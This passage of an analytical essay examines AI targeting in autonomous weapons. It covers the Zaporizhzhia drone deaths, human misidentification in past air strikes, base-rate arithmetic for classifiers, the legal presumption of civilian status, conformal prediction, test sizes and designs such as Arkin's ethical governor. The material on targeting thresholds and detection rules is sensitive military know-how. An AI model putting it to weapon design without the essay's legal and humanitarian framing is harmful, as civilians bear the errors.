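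Kokhanovskyy said that his company had not repeated the test. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits AI in the last stage of an attack. But according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces are testing in Crimea systems that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

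Much more physical evidence exists for the Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an autonomous version of the Molniya, a cheap mass-produced drone, had killed them. Three days before the attack, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) had reported such drones in the region.

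The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks on the city contained cameras and small Nvidia computers that sell for a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. The memory was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see stored images of the terrain and code for the kinds of objects the drones were to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

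The investigators believe that the operators trained the software to recognise objects such as propane tanks, programmed a route to a particular petrol station and left the software to choose the exact target there. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building before reaching the station, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The three people in Zaporizhzhia died because the drone flew into a building while its software was set to find gas tanks, although Gault cites the New York Times article when he writes that Russian drones are deciding which humans to kill.

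These deaths therefore show what can happen when a weapon has no category for people. They are not evidence that the software mistakes civilians for soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". A pilot with a video link might have noticed the people sheltering and turned away, while a program that looks only for propane tanks would not. Even perfect recognition would not have made the attack lawful, because a petrol station is normally a civilian object and a propane tank looks the same whether it supplies an army or a kitchen.

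The evidence that the drone acted autonomously is strong but incomplete. It comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Meduza points out that the New York Times showed the wreckage of two similar drones, but not of the one that killed the three. The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering. It is less certain whether the program had already picked a tank when the drone hit the wall.

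An earlier incident may come closer to software choosing people. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the V2U, a Russian drone that reportedly uses YOLOv5, a common object detector, to find vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection. But it also reports that V2Us intercepted that June and July carried mobile network modems, which were absent from those intercepted in the autumn. An operator could therefore have redirected the drones in May.

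### What people saw in Uruzgan and Kabul

Human observers with hours of video have made similar mistakes. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the American army's investigation of the strike on the convoy in Uruzgan on 21 February 2010, found that it had killed as many as 23 Afghans and hurt 12. American soldiers were operating nearby, and intercepted radio traffic suggested that the Taliban were gathering. The drone crew misread the passengers' ages and thought they could see rifles. When the passengers stopped to pray, a crew member took it as a sign that they were Taliban.

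The convoy later turned away from the American soldiers. This should have counted as evidence that it was not going to attack them, but some of those involved thought it was trying to outflank them. After the strike, the video showed the women's brightly coloured clothes. McHale concluded that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not hostile, and that poorly functioning command posts had failed to give the ground commander the evidence he needed.

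In Kabul on 29 August 2021, an American drone killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla, the kind of car Ahmadi drove. Observers followed him for about eight hours. They saw him stop at his employer's office, which they associated with Islamic State, pick up a bag and load heavy containers, which held water, into the car.

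Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to see new evidence as support for what one already believes. The observers expected a bomb, and each ordinary act made them more confident. A man with water for his family and a man with explosives might load a car in much the same way, so the loading should hardly have changed their estimate of whether the car held a bomb.

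Said also found that a child was visible at the house about two minutes before the launch, though he added that an observer would have had to be looking for one. Missing the child was a different kind of error from mistaking the water for explosives. Better software might have detected the child in the video, but the video did not show what was in the containers.

### How often do people misidentify civilians?

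These two strikes do not establish how often human observers are wrong. Neither does Trabucco and Heller's figure that misidentification caused nearly half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, because it is a share of casualties rather than of identifications. If 50 of 100 civilian deaths resulted from mistaken identity, soldiers might have made those mistakes in 500 identifications or in 50,000. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with a classifier's false positive rate.

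A 2017 New York Times investigation by Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal comes closer to measuring misidentification, because it started from strikes rather than known mistakes. The journalists visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that about one in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate that the American-led coalition acknowledged. In about half of those cases, they found no sign of an Islamic State target nearby. Roughly one strike in ten therefore seems to have killed civilians without an evident military target. This is only a rough guide to misidentification, because some of those strikes may have hit the wrong building or aimed at fighters who had left, and the area may not have been typical.

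The journalists' count differs from the coalition's partly because the coalition relied heavily on aerial video, while Khan and Gopal visited the sites and spoke to survivors. Khan later studied American military records and reported in 2021 that the military had cited misidentification in only about 4 per cent of its cases. At the sites she visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

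An army can also hide its mistakes through how it labels the dead. Leaked documents on Operation Haymaker, an American campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013, showed that air strikes had killed more than 200 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets. Their source said the military recorded the others as enemies killed in action unless evidence emerged that they were not. Some may well have been fighters, but no one could tell from the records how many.

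The dead in Kabul could have gone into the records the same way. The Pentagon at first said that it had stopped an imminent attack, and cited a second explosion as evidence of a bomb in the car. Journalists reached the house, interviewed the family and obtained security-camera footage of Ahmadi filling containers with water. The Pentagon admitted its mistake 19 days after the strike. If the strike had happened in a remote valley, it might have stayed in the records as a success, and a program trained on those records would have learned to classify a man loading containers into a white Corolla as a target.

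### Does human review catch the mistakes?

Review works best when the reviewer has information the first observer lacked. The officers who checked whether Lavender's targets were men had no new evidence about whether those men were militants, so their approval mostly repeated the program's classification. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Gault that people tend to trust such systems, especially when they are tired, stressed or short of time, as soldiers usually are.

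In Uruzgan the analysts did notice the children, but their warning went through the drone crew and was weaker by the time it reached the ground commander. Such a warning is of little use if the people who disagree with it can change it before the commander hears it. Said recommended that future strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge the prevailing view.

Software could do part of that job. Drawing on an analysis of several thousand incidents of civilian harm, Lewis and Ilachinski propose a program that monitors the area around a target and alerts the crew when another person appears. It might have drawn attention to the child in Kabul. They also suggest software that compares new images with those used to estimate civilian deaths, and a tracker that warns a crew when it starts following the wrong vehicle. The tracker would not have helped Ahmadi, because the observers followed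 the car they meant to follow.

A false alarm could do serious harm if it delayed a strike on someone who really was driving a bomb towards an airport. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they knew of no military choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

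## How certain must an identification be before an attack?

A classifier can correctly label 95 per cent of the people it examines and still be wrong about most of those it marks as targets. Suppose a drone watches a town of 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, and its classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of each group. It marks 95 fighters as targets, but it also marks 495 civilians, so only about 16 per cent of the people it marks are fighters.

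A mark from the same classifier is much more reliable on a stretch of front where 9,900 of the 10,000 people are fighters. There it marks 9,405 fighters and 5 civilians, so more than 99.9 per cent of the people it marks are fighters. Its accuracy is 95 per cent in both places, so a commander cannot judge from that figure alone how certain to be that a marked person is a fighter.

### How the place changes the odds

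The difference comes from the base rate, the share of fighters among the people in view. In the town, the odds that a randomly chosen person is a fighter are 1 to 99. The classifier marks a fighter with probability 0.95 and a civilian with probability 0.05, so a mark multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, the likelihood ratio. The odds that a marked person is a fighter are therefore 19 to 99, a probability of about 16 per cent.

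To be 90 per cent sure, the commander needs odds of 9 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 891. If the classifier still recognises 95 per cent of the fighters, its false-positive rate has to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.11 per cent, so that it wrongly identifies only about 11 civilians in the whole town as fighters. If a second classifier had the original error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, adding it would raise the commander's certainty from 16 to 78 per cent. Their mistakes probably would not be independent, because both classifiers are likely to mislabel the same farmer in an old army jacket.

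At the front, most of the certainty comes from knowing where the people are. Anyone who called all 10,000 people there fighters without looking at them would be right 99 per cent of the time. The classifier still has a 5 per cent chance of marking each civilian as a fighter, the same as in the town, and a commander who looks only at the share of strikes that hit fighters will not notice this risk. The commander may also be wrong about how many civilians are there. If 2,000 of the 10,000 people are villagers who never left, the classifier will mark about 100 of them as fighters.

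Sari (2026) expects AI to extend autonomous weapons from places where civilians are mostly absent to a wider range of environments. A weapon's good record where there are few civilians is weak evidence of how it will perform where there are more. An army that wants to know the base rate has to find out where civilians are. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme that called for real-time mapping of civilians before an attack.

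### What the law requires

No treaty puts a number on the doubt that triggers the presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1) of AP I. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe how the negotiators of the 1970s left the question open by adopting neither of two proposals. Australia proposed that the presumption last until someone established the person's status. Belgium and Britain wanted it to last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose the person was about to commit a hostile act.

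States and courts have since interpreted the rule in different ways. Adil Haque compares several interpretations in *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Just Security), and Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts add others in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023).

| Who | When doubt rules out an attack |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | When there is any uncertainty |
| Britain and France | When substantial doubt remains, but without overriding the duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation |
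| Norway | Depends on the consequences of not attacking |
| ICRC | Depends on the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do |
| Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal, Galić case (2003) | When it is not reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant |
| United States, 2023 manual | When the attacker lacks an honest belief that the target is lawful, or has only speculation to go on |

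Read literally, the Dutch version would rule out almost every attack that relies on a classifier, because a classifier's scores nearly always leave some uncertainty. Schmitt and Schauss reply that armies have always attacked despite some doubt, and that the negotiators never meant to prohibit such attacks. They are probably right, but their reply doesn't settle how much doubt should rule out an attack.

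The revised American manual rejects a "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on circumstances such as the time available, the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, objects in *What's In a Presumption?* (Articles of War) that a presumption gives little guidance until people know what rebuts it. He also distinguishes a commander's good faith, meaning honest belief, from reasonableness, which depends on whether the facts justify that belief.

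The difference between an honest belief and a reasonable one can be very large when a classifier makes the identification. A commander who has heard that the software is 95 per cent accurate may honestly believe that everyone it marks in the town is a fighter, and be wrong about five in six of them because few people there are fighters. A standard that required only good faith would excuse him, but an objective standard would not if a reasonable commander would have asked about the base rate.

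Military lawyers have the same difficulty in practice. One complains in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (Articles of War) that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that lawyers must now advise commanders to presume civilian status without being able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption.

Nasu and Watts criticise the manual for a different reason. They think the American presumption goes too far because it applies from the start, whereas the treaty's rule applies only when an attacker is in doubt. For an army that uses classifiers, the American version is safer because a badly trained classifier may give the farmer in the army jacket a score of 0.99 for "target". An operator who trusts that score will have no doubt, so the treaty's rule would not apply.

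American forces have also set standards of certainty in words. In Iraq and Afghanistan, their rules required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that the target was legitimate. For counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, a 2013 policy required "near certainty" about the target. Michael Schmitt lists these standards in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023), but argues that the law sets no single threshold for all attacks. People can apply phrases like these, but a classifier compares its score with a numerical threshold that someone has to choose.

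### The duty to look again

An attacker may have to gather more evidence even when the doubt is too small to forbid the attack. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, quotes the ICRC's 1987 commentary on AP I, under which commanders must call for additional information "even if there is only slight doubt". This duty is especially important at the front, where location alone makes each person 99 per cent likely to be a fighter, which might satisfy most of the standards in the table. But if the commander has a working classifier and time to use it, Article 57's duty to verify targets requires him to use it, because it can reduce the number of civilians his weapons would strike from 100 to 5.

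More observation helps only if it can distinguish a military target from a civilian one. In September 2015 the American-led coalition bombed two houses in Mosul and killed four members of the Razzo family. According to Haque, the coalition had reports that Islamic State was using a building on the same road, along with 95 minutes of drone video from three days. The video showed no women or children. It showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars, which analysts interpreted as "access control".

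Haque objects that evidence equally consistent with civilian and military use does not help an attacker verify the target. If men would open the gate in 80 per cent of such recordings, both for family homes and for Islamic State safe houses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, even after another hour of men opening the gate. The coalition concluded that the strike was lawful. Haque thinks that the evidence did not satisfy the rule on doubt under any of its main readings, though he adds that parts of the coalition's report remain secret.

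### How much risk of error is permissible?

Schmitt and Schauss argue that an attacker may accept more doubt about a more valuable target. They express this as a formula, which they offer as a way of thinking and not as something for commanders to calculate. For an attack on one person, it comes down to three quantities. Let p be the probability that the identification is correct, V the military value of killing a real target, and H the harm of killing a civilian by mistake. The chance that the weapon kills is the same in either case, so it cancels out. The attack is acceptable if

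p × V > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + V)

If V and H are equal, the attacker needs to be more than 50 per cent certain. If V is a ninth of H, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. If V is nine times H, it falls to 10 per cent, and the formula permits an attack on someone who is almost 90 per cent likely to be a civilian.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, criticizes balancing military against humanitarian considerations for this reason. He argues that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to prevent a death, and that killing civilians intentionally is worse than killing them as a side effect. He therefore holds that a soldier must at minimum reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, however valuable the target would be. Haque later described this minimum as a clear preponderance of reliable evidence.

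Above the minimum, the certainty Haque requires depends on the stakes. Schmitt and Schauss summarise his example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents, which is Haque's highest level of certainty. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, a lower level, reasonable confidence, is enough. The minimum, reasonable belief, is enough only if they are about to attack a substantially larger group. Haque does not give percentages for these levels. One way to represent his moral asymmetry is to multiply the harm, H, by a weight. With a weight of nine, a target whose value equals the harm would require 90 per cent certainty instead of 50.

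Schmitt and Schauss defend balancing by comparing it with proportionality, the rule that allows an attack on a military target to kill some bystanders if the expected harm is not excessive. The comparison is weak because proportionality assumes that the target is lawful, which is what is in doubt here. Schmitt's position is also closer to Haque's than the balancing formula implies. In 2016 he and two colleagues urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status wherever most of the evidence indicated that a person was a civilian, or where the officer was not "fairly confident" that the person was a lawful target.

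Scholars also disagree about how much evidence an attack requires, known as the *quantum of proof*. According to Schmitt and Schauss, Corn has proposed a standard that varies with the target. Reasonable suspicion would be enough for ordinary enemy soldiers and equipment. Attacking a civilian for taking part in hostilities would require a preponderance of evidence, and attacking an unconventional target far from the fighting would require something like clear and convincing proof. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies to Haque by proposing preponderance of the evidence as the threshold, partly because relying on soldiers' beliefs raises conceptual and practical problems. A threshold based on evidence instead of belief suits software, which produces scores but has no beliefs to examine.

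"Barely more likely than not" is nevertheless a poor standard for a weapon that strikes many people. If an army attacked 100 people who were each 60 per cent likely to be fighters, it would expect to kill 40 civilians. Such a low standard is easiest to defend when soldiers have seconds to save their own lives. Haque holds that soldiers must either accept the risk needed to reach the required certainty or hold their fire. Waiting is much less risky when only a drone is in danger, and the exception that Britain and France make for the safety of troops then hardly applies unless the target threatens someone else.

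### How well must a machine perform?

One can judge a machine by its error rate instead of setting a level of certainty for each attack. Sparrow describes three standards for recognising surrender, and they apply equally well to recognising civilians.

The least demanding standard is actual human performance, which a machine meets if it makes no more mistakes than real soldiers in the field. The roboticist Ronald Arkin defends this standard. The argument for it is that replacing soldiers with a better machine would save lives. Trabucco and Heller argue that banning such machines would mean preferring more deaths to fewer just because humans do the killing. They propose breaking each identification into tasks, such as telling a sickle from a rifle, and comparing soldiers with machines on each one. This research is necessary because casualty figures do not give an error rate for soldiers.

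Sparrow's middle standard, reasonable expectation, requires a machine to recognize surrender as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to do so. Soldiers are sometimes negligent, or do not try to find out whether an enemy has surrendered, but nobody thinks that this meets their obligation to him. The argument for holding machines to this standard is that people who surrender are owed no less when an army sends a robot instead of a soldier.

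The most demanding standard is near-perfect identification. Because human senses and minds are limited, we may excuse a careful soldier who mistakenly attacks someone who has surrendered, but the soldier still had a duty never to do so. Sparrow sees no obvious upper limit on how well machines could recognise objects or intentions, so human limits need not set the standard for them. He calls the case for near perfection contentious but arguable.

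Suppose soldiers in practice fire on 10 of every 100 enemies who surrender to them, careful soldiers fire on 4, and a machine fires on 6. The machine meets a standard based on how soldiers actually perform, but not one based on what can reasonably be expected of them. It saves lives only if the army does not use it much more often than it used soldiers. If 500 people try to surrender to machines where 100 would have surrendered to soldiers, the number wrongly attacked rises from 10 to 30.

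A standard of reasonable expectation fits the law best, since Articles 41 and 57 base an attacker's duties on what the attacker should recognise and can feasibly check. Irreducible error often makes near-perfect accuracy impossible. A machine could still come close to never attacking a protected person by holding fire in every doubtful case, but it would need a reliable way to detect when an identification is doubtful.

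### Calibrated scores and declining to decide

The simplest way to represent doubt is as a calibrated probability, but a classifier's scores are calibrated only for the mix of people the developer checked them on. If half of those people were fighters and half civilians, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. In the town, where the prior odds that a person is a fighter are 1 to 99, the same score means the person is only about 8 per cent likely to be one.

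A developer can correct for this if she knows the new base rate and if fighters and civilians in the town look much like those in her data. In practice she may have only a rough estimate of the base rate. If fighters make up between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the town, the corrected probability could be anywhere from 4 to 32 per cent. The system should display that range, because a single figure of 8 per cent would hide the uncertainty about how many fighters are in the town.

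The system can also leave a case unclassified. The developer sets an upper and a lower threshold, and the system outputs "target" for scores above the upper one, "protected" for scores below the lower one, and no label for scores in between. This is most useful when someone can then gather better evidence, for instance by sending a second drone with a metal detector to the men digging beside the road. If nobody can, the rule on doubt suggests that the weapon should treat the person as protected.

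A system that declines to classify doubtful cases will miss some fighters, and it can also overwhelm the people who review those cases. If it refers 500 people an hour to one officer, the officer has about seven seconds for each, which is less than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender's targets. Declining also doesn't prevent confident mistakes, because the system would not refer the farmer with a score of 0.99 to the officer.

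### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible labels and limits how often the set leaves out the correct one. The developer first chooses an acceptable error rate, say 5 per cent. She then collects calibration cases, which are people whose true status she knows and whose data she kept out of training. For each person, she calculates a "strangeness", which is 1 minus the score the classifier gave to the correct label.

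With 999 calibration cases, she ranks the strangeness values from lowest to highest and takes the 950th. Suppose it is 0.8. The system then gives each new person every label with a strangeness of at most 0.8, which means a score of at least 0.2. A person who scores 0.9 for "target" and 0.1 for "protected" gets only the label "target". A person who scores 0.7 for "target" and 0.3 for "protected" gets both labels, and the weapon should not fire.

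The guarantee is that

probability that the set contains the true label ≥ 1 − α

where α is the chosen error rate, here 0.05. The proof is short. If the new person comes from the same population as the 999 others, that person's strangeness is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 950. The argument works for any classifier. A bad one simply gives more people both labels.

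However, the guarantee covers the average error rate across everyone, so a system can meet it even if its error rate for civilians is high. At the front, a system that labels everyone "target" is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, which is within the 5 per cent limit, but it misidentifies every civilian.

The developer can fix this by calibrating on protected people alone. To limit the false-positive rate to 0.11 per cent, the developer needs at least 909 of them, and with exactly 909, the weapon may fire only on someone whose "target" score is higher than all of theirs. This still does not guarantee that most of the people the weapon marks are fighters. If a threshold this strict picks out only 20 of the town's 100 fighters, along with 11 civilians, more than a third of the people marked are civilians.

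The proof also assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means that swapping one for the other would not change the probabilities. This assumption fails in war because reliable labels exist mostly for people whom an army has captured or investigated, and because fighters adapt to the system. Civilian behaviour also changes. If harvest brings thousands of farmers into the fields with long-handled tools, the share of civilians who score above the threshold might rise from 0.1 to 2 per cent, and the operator could not detect this from the guarantee.

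Engineers can recalibrate with fresh data, and some versions of the method adjust the threshold as mistakes are discovered. Those versions need fairly prompt feedback on whether each answer was right, which an army often cannot get after an air strike.

### How many trials would support a claimed error rate?

A test has to be large to show that mistakes are rare. If a classifier misclassifies protected people at a true rate e, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/e. So n trials without a mistake support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/n.

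| Claimed false-positive rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.11% | about 2,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

To show that its error rate is within the 0.11 per cent limit for the town, the classifier therefore has to identify about 2,700 protected people without a mistake. If it makes one mistake, the developer needs about 4,300 trials to support the same claim.

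Only protected people count towards these numbers, because correctly identifying a soldier tells us nothing about how often the classifier gets civilians wrong. The trials must also be independent, and a thousand video frames of one man are much closer to one trial than to a thousand. Even a perfect result with the 25 volunteers in the 2018 drone experiment on violent acts would support only the claim that the software errs on fewer than about 12 per cent of people.

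An overall error rate can also hide a group on which the software fails. If only 30 of 2,700 trials include wounded soldiers, even a perfect score supports only the claim that the error rate for the wounded is no more than about 10 per cent. To support the same 0.11 per cent limit for wounded soldiers, surrendering soldiers, medics and farmers with tools, the army would need about 2,700 trials for each group, and more if it wants separate figures for night and fog. Staged scenes and simulation can supply that many trials cheaply, but the resulting error rates apply only to actors and simulated people.

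Developers can also get an error-free result by chance if they test enough times. A classifier with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 trials without a mistake. If a company tests ten versions with this error rate, each on a separate set of 300 people, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The tester should therefore choose the version and the threshold before testing and report every attempt. Retraining changes the classifier, so the old result no longer supports the claimed error rate. An army whose opponents change their clothing every few weeks may have to retrain its classifier before it has finished testing the previous version.

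## How can a targeting constraint be written for a learned system?

Testing a weapon on 2,700 protected people is useful only once someone has decided what the weapon should detect. The order "do not attack civilians" doesn't specify this. Soldiers can follow it because they can fill in what it leaves out. A program calculates scores from pixels or heat readings, so a programmer can only write a rule about those scores, such as "do not fire if the score for 'civilian' is above 0.2". A weapon can follow that rule every time and still kill civilians, because some civilians will score below 0.2.

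Engineers need a specification exact enough for a tester to check whether a system meets it. If an army puts only the legal phrase into a contract, it leaves its supplier to choose the proxies, the labels and the threshold. In *Collaboration without over reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute support considering IHL at the design stage, but warn that the demand for military AI to be "lawful by design" could lead states to rely too much on industry. Even if a company writes the detailed rule, the commander who uses the weapon still has to know it.

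### Four rules for one checkpoint

Suppose an army wants to send an autonomous drone against a checkpoint. Three uniformed soldiers with rifles stand at the barrier beside an armoured car. A fourth soldier, the unit's cook, is making lunch in a T-shirt. A farmer in an old army jacket, who carries a rifle to protect his sheep, is waiting to go through. A wounded soldier lies unconscious by the sandbags, in uniform, with his rifle next to him. The army may target the three soldiers at the barrier and the cook, but not the farmer or the wounded man.

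The developer could write the rule **by legal category**: "attack combatants who are not hors de combat". Applied perfectly, this gives the right answer for all six people. But the camera doesn't record who has enlisted, so the classifier has to rely on cues it learned from labelled examples. If it relies on camouflage, it will mark the farmer and miss the cook. If it relies on closeness to military equipment, it may mark everyone. The classifier will wrongly mark protected people who resemble the combatants in its training data, and a lawyer won't be able to detect this by reading the rule, because the rule itself is correct.

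A rule **by appearance** might be "attack anyone in camouflage who has a rifle". A tester can check both features in an image. At the checkpoint, the rule marks the three soldiers at the barrier, the farmer and, if a rifle within reach counts, the wounded man. It misses the cook. Two of the five people it marks are protected, but anyone who reads the rule can ask about farmers and the wounded before the drone takes off. The developer could add "and is standing" to exclude the wounded man, but this would also exclude any soldier who lies down to shoot.

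A rule **by observed conduct**, such as "attack anyone who is firing at our troops", marks nobody as a target at lunchtime. If a patrol approaches and the three soldiers open fire, it marks them for as long as they keep shooting, but not the other three people. Most of its errors are missed targets, which endanger the patrol because the drone can't help until the patrol comes under fire. Changing "firing" to "aiming" would protect the patrol better but put the farmer at more risk, since he might point his rifle at the patrol while handing it over for inspection.

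The last option is to write the rule **by place, time and type of object**, such as "attack one armoured vehicle within 100 metres of this point in the next ten minutes". The software needs only a position, a clock and a vehicle detector. It makes no judgement about any of the six people, although the explosion may kill all of them. The commander must judge beforehand whether the expected harm to the farmer and the wounded man is excessive. If the commander does not know they are there, the farmer and the wounded man suffer the consequences of that error, and the wounded man cannot move away.

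In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) say users should be able to set limits of this last kind. They explain that ships' close-in guns and similar air-defence weapons have raised fewer concerns because they stay in one place, have an operator nearby and fire at simple targets. A drone that searches for vehicles also has a fairly simple target, but it moves away from its operator. With some existing weapons, the user must enter new limits for every mission, while others have several pre-programmed modes. They note that entering the limits makes the user think about which ones the mission needs.

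A time limit matters because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose civilians reach another checkpoint at random, one every ten minutes on average, and each stays for five minutes. If the commander sees no civilians and the drone strikes one minute later, there is about a 10 per cent chance that a civilian is present. If it strikes after five minutes or more, the chance is about 39 per cent. A precise limit can still be a bad one. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone's operators had apparently specified both a place and a type of object, but the place was a petrol station.

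| Rule | What the software must recognise | What it marks at the checkpoint | Who bears the typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal category | Membership and incapacity | Depends on the cues it has learned | Protected people who resemble combatants in the training data |
| Appearance | Camouflage and a rifle | Three soldiers, the farmer and the wounded man | Armed civilians and wounded soldiers |
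| Conduct | Firing at troops | Nobody, then the three soldiers once they fire | Troops who must wait for a hostile act |
| Place, time and object | Position, time and an armoured vehicle | The armoured car | People near the vehicle |

A developer can combine these rules. Requiring a person to be inside a given area *and* firing at troops will mark fewer protected people than either condition alone, but will produce more misses. Joining the conditions with "or" has the opposite effect. "In camouflage or carrying a rifle" would mark the farmer even if he had left his army jacket at home.

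### Permitting an attack and stopping one

The same detector can be much more or less dangerous depending on how the weapon uses its output. A permitting detector selects the target and triggers the weapon to fire, while a stopping detector can only cancel an attack that a person has already ordered.

Imagine a detector that recognises 60 per cent of protected people and mistakes 5 per cent of lawful targets for protected people. A drone crew orders 100 attacks, each on one person, and ten of those people are protected. If the detector is used to stop attacks, it cancels six of the ten mistaken ones and four or five of the 90 lawful ones. The other four protected people die, as they would have without the detector.

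Now suppose the army dispenses with the crew's orders and lets the drone attack anyone the detector does not recognise as protected. In a village of 1,000 civilians, the 400 it misses become possible targets, even though the software and its error rates are unchanged. A miss now authorises an attack, whereas a miss by the stopping detector changed nothing. A permitting detector that looks for fighters has a similar problem, because each false alarm marks a protected person as a target.

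The rule therefore has to specify what happens when the detector finds nothing. If a stopping detector finds nothing, the attack goes ahead, which is acceptable only if someone had a good reason to order it. If a permitting detector that is meant to detect fighters finds none, the weapon does not fire.

Stopping an attack can cause harm. If the strike was meant to save a patrol under fire, a false alarm that cancels it may lead to soldiers' deaths, and a missile diverted in its last seconds still has to land somewhere. But these harms fall mainly on the army that chose the detector, or can be reduced by choosing a safe place for the missile to land, while a farmer wrongly marked as a fighter can't choose the detector or reduce the harm.

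### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin and his colleagues built an "ethical governor" for a simulated drone. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. Separate control software proposes an attack, and the governor allows or blocks it.

The governor first checks whether the drone's sensors have identified the target with enough certainty for the mission. It then goes through a list of prohibitions, each written as a logical formula. One forbids attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark. If no prohibition applies, the governor checks whether the mission's orders require the attack. Finally, it searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least harm to civilians. If even that combination would do too much harm relative to the target's importance, the governor blocks the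 attack.

In one simulation the drone found enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral inside an area where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

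As a whole, the governor is a stopping device because it can block attacks but never starts one. The drone still relies on a permitting detector to find the soldiers, which was right in these simulations. Arkin has acknowledged that accurate identification is a major assumption of the work. If a classifier gives the farmer at the checkpoint a score of 0.97 for "combatant", the orders call for attacks on armed men there, and no prohibition applies, the governor will correctly apply its rules to a false classification and let the drone kill him.

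*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a more recent paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a method for testing such a system. It starts with the claim that a weapon "acts ethically" and divides it into smaller claims until a tester can check each one by observation. The method then simulates many versions of a mission and gives the weapon a readiness score. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the legal minimum, and higher numbers mean that it exceeds that minimum. An optional letter records further ethical abilities, such as making a deliberate effort to reduce civilian harm.

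Dividing the claim up shows which evidence the verdict depends on. Part of that evidence will be that the weapon correctly recognised its target. A tester can check this easily in a simulation, where the programmer decided which figures were soldiers, but not in a real village.

### MinAI and warnings to operators

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a much simpler system called MinAI, short for "minimally-just" AI, which they contrast with "maximally-just" systems such as Arkin's governor. A person chooses the target through the normal military process. As the weapon approaches, it looks for a short list of things it should not hit, such as a red cross, a signal of surrender or someone who is hors de combat. If it unexpectedly finds one, it abandons the attack. Galliott and Scholz argue that a system that tries to reason about everything the law permits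 has more chances to introduce fatal errors.

If a crew ordered a strike on the checkpoint, MinAI might detect the wounded man and call it off. If it failed to detect him, the strike would go ahead. MinAI offers very little to the farmer, who has no emblem, isn't surrendering and isn't hurt. The short list mostly protects people who display their status or whose condition is visible, which leaves out most civilians. Galliott and Scholz also acknowledge that some items on the list are harder than others. A developer could start with emblems and add the wounded once detectors can recognise them well enough.

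Lewis and Ilachinski propose alerts that leave the decision to people, for example a warning that another person has walked into the target area. They argue that debate about military AI has concentrated on the duty not to attack civilians and neglected the duty to take precautions to protect them. Alerts help meet the second duty. They can also cover people who are not on MinAI's list, since a program can report that someone has arrived without working out whether that person is a farmer.

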